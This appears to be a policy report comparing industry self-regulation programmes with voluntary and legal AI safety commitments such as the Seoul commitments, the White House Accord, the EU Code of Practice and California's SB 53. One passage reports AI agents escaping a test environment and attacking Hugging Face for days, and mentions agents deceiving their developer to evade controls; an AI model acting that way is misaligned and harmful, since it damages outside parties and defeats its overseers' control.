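Berliner and Prakash examined about 2,950 large American firms, including 42 members, from 2000 to 2010. They used analysts' yearly ratings of each firm's "strengths" and "concerns". Strengths such as a recycling programme or a written human rights policy cost fairly little. Concerns such as hazardous waste or labour abuses at suppliers are expensive to fix.

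After joining, members gained about 1.1 more strengths than non-members over the same period, but also about 0.5 more concerns. Berliner and Prakash concluded that members took cheap steps and avoided costly ones. They got similar results when they compared each member with five non-members of similar size and profit.

Joining a UN programme may attract journalists, and an analyst may record a concern because a firm has been in the news. Berliner and Prakash tested for this and found that members got extra scrutiny of their strengths but not of their concerns. Firms may also have joined because a scandal was already building, in which case their ratings would have got worse anyway. Matching firms on size, profit and sector can't rule that out.

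The Compact has one penalty, expelling companies that stop filing reports, and it uses this often. From January to October 2015 it expelled 984 companies while 1,072 new participants joined, according to a blog at Copenhagen Business School. Larsen (2015) notes in *The delisting dilemma* that more than 13,000 companies had joined by the end of that year, but only 8,300 were still active.

Expulsion mostly removes small firms. *A Resource Dependence Perspective on Delistings from the United Nations Global Compact* (2018), a study of 15,853 current and former participants, found that large and listed companies were less likely to be expelled. Early joiners were more likely to be expelled than later ones, so early membership may not be a sign of commitment in every programme.

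For listed companies, the threat of exposure may matter more than the threat of expulsion. The Compact's website marks firms that have missed a report, and *The Penalization of Non-Communicating UN Global Compact's Companies by Investors* estimates that their shares lost an average of 1.6% over five trading days. A company worth $10 billion would lose $160 million, far more than a report costs to write. But the threat of exposure gives firms a reason to file a report, whatever it contains. Berliner and Prakash could not test whether expulsion improves conduct, because only four of the 42 members they studied had been expelled.

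### Which features differed

| Programme | Outside audits | Penalty | Regulation | Members compared with non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, to 2001 | None required | None used | Industry hoped to avoid new rules | Emissions no better or worse; fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care, from 2005 | Management systems only | Loss of membership | Law covered most of the original codes | No clear further gain |
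| Climate Challenge | None | None | Government considering permits | Early joiners better; late joiners no different |
| Global Compact | None | Expulsion for not reporting | None | More cheap steps; more serious problems |
| ISO 14001 | Yes | Loss of certificate | Varies by country | Mixed, with several good results |

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management, and a plant needs an outside audit to get certified. Berliner and Prakash cite studies in which certified American plants complied better with air pollution law and certified Mexican plants reported better compliance, as well as a British study that found no improvement. Responsible Care modelled its certification on ISO 14001, but the results differed. Selection is one possible explanation, because plants choose to seek an ISO certificate, whereas Responsible Care members had to accept audits or leave. The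 researchers tried to correct for this, but probably not completely.

The most favourable account of self-regulation concerns nuclear power. King and Lenox cite the sociologist Joseph Rees, who credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a US industry body, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, regulation limited competition between them, and the government's nuclear regulator backed it. Twice the institute passed its assessment of a member to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees's evidence is a case history, though, with no group of non-members to compare with the institute's members.

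### How far this applies to AI developers

Like nuclear power, AI has few companies, and most of the leading Western developers signed the Seoul commitments, which makes a comparison with non-members difficult. Of the original sixteen signatories, ten had published a safety framework by December 2025 (63%), compared with two of the four that joined later (50%). This fits the Climate Challenge pattern, as do the lower scores of the companies that joined the White House commitments late. However, one more framework among the late joiners would reverse the Seoul result.

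AI developers are also highly visible, which ought to make them more willing to join. In both Responsible Care and the Climate Challenge, well-known firms were among the keenest to join. But King and Lenox argue that if outsiders cannot measure what members do, membership can work as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad firms look alike. King and Lenox could measure what members did because chemical plants had to report their emissions by law. No public register records how often an AI company skips a test or overrides its own threshold.

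The comparison is hardest when the incidents are rare. Suppose each AI company has a 5% chance of a severe incident every year, and ten companies sign a commitment that halves it. Over five years, or 50 company-years, the chance of seeing no incident would be about 28% if the commitment worked and 8% if it did nothing, so even a clean record would be weak evidence of success. By contrast, the study of chemical accidents covered nearly 3,000 plants over 14 years.

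King and Lenox measured emissions because accidents were too rare to reveal much about a single firm. The closest equivalent for AI would be conduct that recurs with every release, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised and kept to its own thresholds. But the Responsible Care results show that a programme can affect routine conduct and accidents differently.

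## Which rules bring contributions closer to promises?

Most of the industry programmes had weak rules, and so do most of the AI commitments. The drafters of the next AI agreement could strengthen it in at least nine ways. Some are supported by decades of evidence and others by little more than theory, and nearly all would give some potential members a reason not to join. That is a serious drawback in AI, because a strict agreement would achieve little without the companies that build the most capable models.

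### What members owe

The simplest rule is to specify a product and the day it is due. The Seoul commitments did this once, for safety frameworks, and twelve of the twenty companies had published one by December 2025. In the Network, the UK came close when it promised detailed testing guidance for later in 2026, which it delivered that July. Before the Network's first meeting, CSIS had urged members to set specific deliverables and timelines. Members rarely leave over a deadline. They are more likely to ask for an easier product or hand in a poor one on time.

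Under assessed shares, a formula sets what each member owes. The CTBTO collected 84% of its assessed dues in 2025, but the United States owes the UN billions for peacekeeping. The American share would also be a problem in AI. The four Network members whose budgets can be estimated (the UK, the US, Canada and Australia) together spend about $110 million a year. If they split that in proportion to GDP, the British bill would fall from $88 million to about $12 million, and the American one would rise from $10 million to about $87 million. Congress would probably rather leave the Network than pay that much.

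Members that can't agree on money can agree on an in-kind package, in which one supplies computing power, another translators and another test questions. CSIS describes a loose version, the US institute's consortium, in which more than 200 companies, universities and other bodies were each expected to contribute to one of nine areas of guidance. This rule should drive away few members, since each gives what it has. But someone has to decide what a translation is worth relative to a month of computing, and the poorest members may always be assigned translation.

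### Who checks

A public register lists what each member supplied. It costs little, and it works best when readers can compare the entries. Few governments try to compare the 113 separate reports under the Biological Weapons Convention. CSIS points to the star ratings that a US road safety agency gives new cars after crash tests. Most manufacturers take part willingly because buyers care about safety. AI safety institutes have no equivalent buyers, so a register of governments would have to work through ministers and journalists, and its effect would probably be weaker.

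In a peer review, members examine one another's records. The closest evidence comes from health and NATO. In health, countries scored themselves 13 points higher on average than visiting experts did. At NATO, officials got three governments to lower their spending figures. The three institutes in the Network's pilot did something similar when they exchanged code to find out why their scores differed. Reviewers may be lenient with colleagues who will review them next year, and a government with something to hide can decline the visit.

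An outside audit costs more and is harder to refuse once members have agreed to it, but its value depends heavily on what the auditor examines. Responsible Care's auditors checked management systems, and researchers found no clear effect on emissions or accidents. For AI tests, Adan and colleagues used AEF-1, a checklist from the AI Evaluator Forum. It covers whether testers had enough access, time and computing power, controlled their own analysis, and were open about their methods. None of the eight evaluations in their study that had an African evaluator documented all of these conditions for the African participants, and Adan and colleagues doubt that many academic evaluations anywhere would. Nearly all members would do badly in the first year of an audit on those terms, which is a good reason to phase it in.

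### What happens after a shortfall

A member can make its promise conditional on what others do. In the earlier three-member example of free riding, the large member paid for six units of testing and all three members shared the cost of four more. The medium member's net benefit was 5.71, but it would rise to 6.52 if that member stopped paying while the others carried on. If the others had promised to fund the four extra units only on condition that everyone paid, stopping would cancel all four and leave the medium member with 5.38, so it would do better by paying.

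In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed a similar arrangement, a pause that would apply only if their main rivals also stopped. Under such a rule, one reluctant member can cancel everybody's contribution. A rule that needs only seven of ten members is less fragile, but it lets three free-ride. Conditional promises also depend on quick and reliable checks, which do not yet exist for an AI pause.

Graded membership gives members different duties and rights, for example as observers, contributors and leaders. The UN sorts offers of peacekeepers into levels, and Japan has encouraged newcomers to biological weapons reporting to start with the forms they can manage. Of the nine rules, this one does most to keep weak members in. There is little evidence that members then move up, and a government may resent being publicly labelled second-class.

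Penalties have the most mixed record. The United States paid $926 million of arrears partly because it risked losing its UN vote. The Global Compact's expulsions mostly removed small firms, and the chemical industry's association never expelled a member for failing to meet its codes. A penalty works when the member wants something only the group can give. The Network could threaten to withhold unpublished test results, but that would worry Kenya far more than the United States, whose companies own most of the models.

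### Three recent arrangements

None of the three arrangements in the table uses assessed shares, in-kind packages or conditional promises. They differ on the other six rules.

| Rule | White House Accord | EU Code of Practice, with the AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated deliverables | Yes, since December 2026 | Yes, in law | Yes, in law |
| Public register | No | List of signatories | Frameworks and model reports public; incident reports confidential |
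| Peer review | Companies meet regularly | Signatories meet the regulator | No |
| Outside audit | Each company hires its own auditor | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; regulator can run its own tests | No |
| Graded duties | No | By chapter and by type of model | By revenue and computing power |
| Penalty | None | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation |

### The White House Accord

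On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, sets up an internal team to check that monitoring, hires an outside auditor or evaluator, and has an independent board committee oversee all of it. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, but it creates no legal duty.

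Dates followed two months later, when Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They said only that they "will aim" for a board committee meeting by the January date.

Anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor, if the company names it. The quality of the audit will be much harder to judge. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so the public may never see the findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the Accord doesn't set up a common auditor or specify a testing method, so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty.

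All six signatories of the White House accord had also signed at Seoul. Microsoft and Amazon had signed at Seoul too, but Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting without signing (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Their reasons are unclear. Microsoft signed the Paris Declaration six weeks later, so it isn't opposed to such texts in general.

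The Accord allows that lawmakers may later adopt its measures. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) had already gone further, because companies said they intended those promises to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. On that view, a voluntary promise is a stopgap and should be judged partly by what the eventual law keeps.

### The EU Code of Practice

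The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and to have a copyright policy. Developers of the most advanced models must also manage risks of large-scale harm. Developers can show that they meet these obligations by following the voluntary Code of Practice. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

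The Commission's page lists 21 full signatories, including eight of the twenty Seoul companies. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). A company that refuses an ordinary voluntary code has no obligations under it, but Meta must still obey the Act in Europe and has given up only the easier way to show compliance. xAI has to show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

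The Code can also become stricter after companies sign it. After a July 2026 taskforce meeting with signatories, the EU's AI Office reported that signatories may rely on "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence (Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*). Such clauses typically let a developer argue that its model adds little danger because rivals already offer something similar. Several companies used much the same reasoning when they weakened their promises to pause.

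The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August, while *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) dates them to 29 August. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received a request because they had not published summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents.

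Staffing limits enforcement of the EU AI Act. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An open letter that Uuk summarises complains that the Act's most demanding duties still rely on companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. With too few inspectors, a legal duty can end up close to self-reporting, though companies can at least be fined for giving the AI Office false answers.

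### Three state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, turns part of the Seoul text into law. According to its preamble, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the major developers already publish safety frameworks, but "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

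| Promise at Seoul | Duty in California |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Publish it, follow it, review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Describe how the company sets and assesses its thresholds |
| Hold back a model that is too dangerous | None, unless the company's own framework requires it |
| Explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part | State, for each new model, how far outside evaluators were involved |
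| Protect model weights | Describe the security measures |

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger.

The duty to follow the framework is the biggest change, because a company that breaks its own rules can now be fined up to $1 million. But the company still writes those rules, so the law gives it a reason to promise less. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause, which the law allows as long as the company publishes the change and a justification.

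California's $1 million fine is 0.005% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, while the EU's cap would be $600 million. Legislators negotiated the fine down from $10 million and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the California Legislature's analysis. In response to opposition, they also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis. Companies can't leave a law the way they leave a strict voluntary code, but opponents can weaken the law before it passes.

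The narrower definition may already matter. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, and there is no sign that this attack did. It might still qualify if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the attack in November, and the caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

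New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers. The audits start in 2028, two years earlier than those California planned and then dropped. Federal law could still override the state laws, as SB 53 acknowledges.

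### A register for one joint test

The Network cannot fine anyone, and a public register is probably the strongest of the nine rules it could adopt at its next meeting. The example below has two invented members, Avaria and Belmora. Several columns follow those that Adan and colleagues used to code members' roles. The columns for staff days and computing cost are new, because the published reports on the joint tests leave them out.

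| Member | Staff days | Computing cost | Model access | Tasks written | Models run | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avaria | 240 (planned 300) | $60,000 | Direct, on its own machines | 90 | 2 | All results |
| Belmora | 85 (planned 60) | $0 (asked for $5,000, got none) | Outputs only, through Avaria | 30 | 0 | Its own language section, if Avaria approves |

Each member would enter its planned contribution in the register before the test and its actual contribution afterwards. Avaria's delivery ratio for staff days is 80% and Belmora's is 142%. A zero entered after the test would mean that the member contributed nothing, whereas a gap in the current reports may only mean that the writer left something out.

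The register could still shame members that lack capacity. A journalist who looked only at computing cost and models run would conclude that Belmora was free riding. Adding the size of each institute would help. If Avaria employs 40 testers and Belmora five, the test took six days per tester in Avaria and 17 in Belmora. The register could also give a reason for every zero, such as "agreed split", "no capacity" or, as here, "asked and refused". Readers could then tell whether Canada and Kenya chose not to run models.

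Some embarrassment from a public register is useful, especially for a rich member whose row is empty because it didn't try. But a member that expects a bad row might skip the test, so the Network could circulate the first register privately and publish the second. The Network would also have to keep the terms of access to unreleased models out of the public version.

If each participant led one part of a test, as Adan and colleagues propose, small institutes would get practice that annotation doesn't give them, and local teams would be more likely to notice when a judge model fails in their language. The main drawback is coordination, as the mismatched scores in the pilot showed, but common software and a shared trial run would help. Giving every member a turn would also take time, though smaller strands would be quicker. With two strands to a test and one leader for each, ten members would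 need five tests before everyone had led once, and the Network has published none since July 2025.

Someone would also have to pay for the computing. Adan and colleagues report that Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but no documented computing power of its own. Free credits from companies would be a poor substitute because none of the access programmes they examined renews automatically, so a leader might be unable to repeat its test a year later. A member might also accept the title of leader and let Singapore do the work, but the register would quickly show that the leader had run no models.
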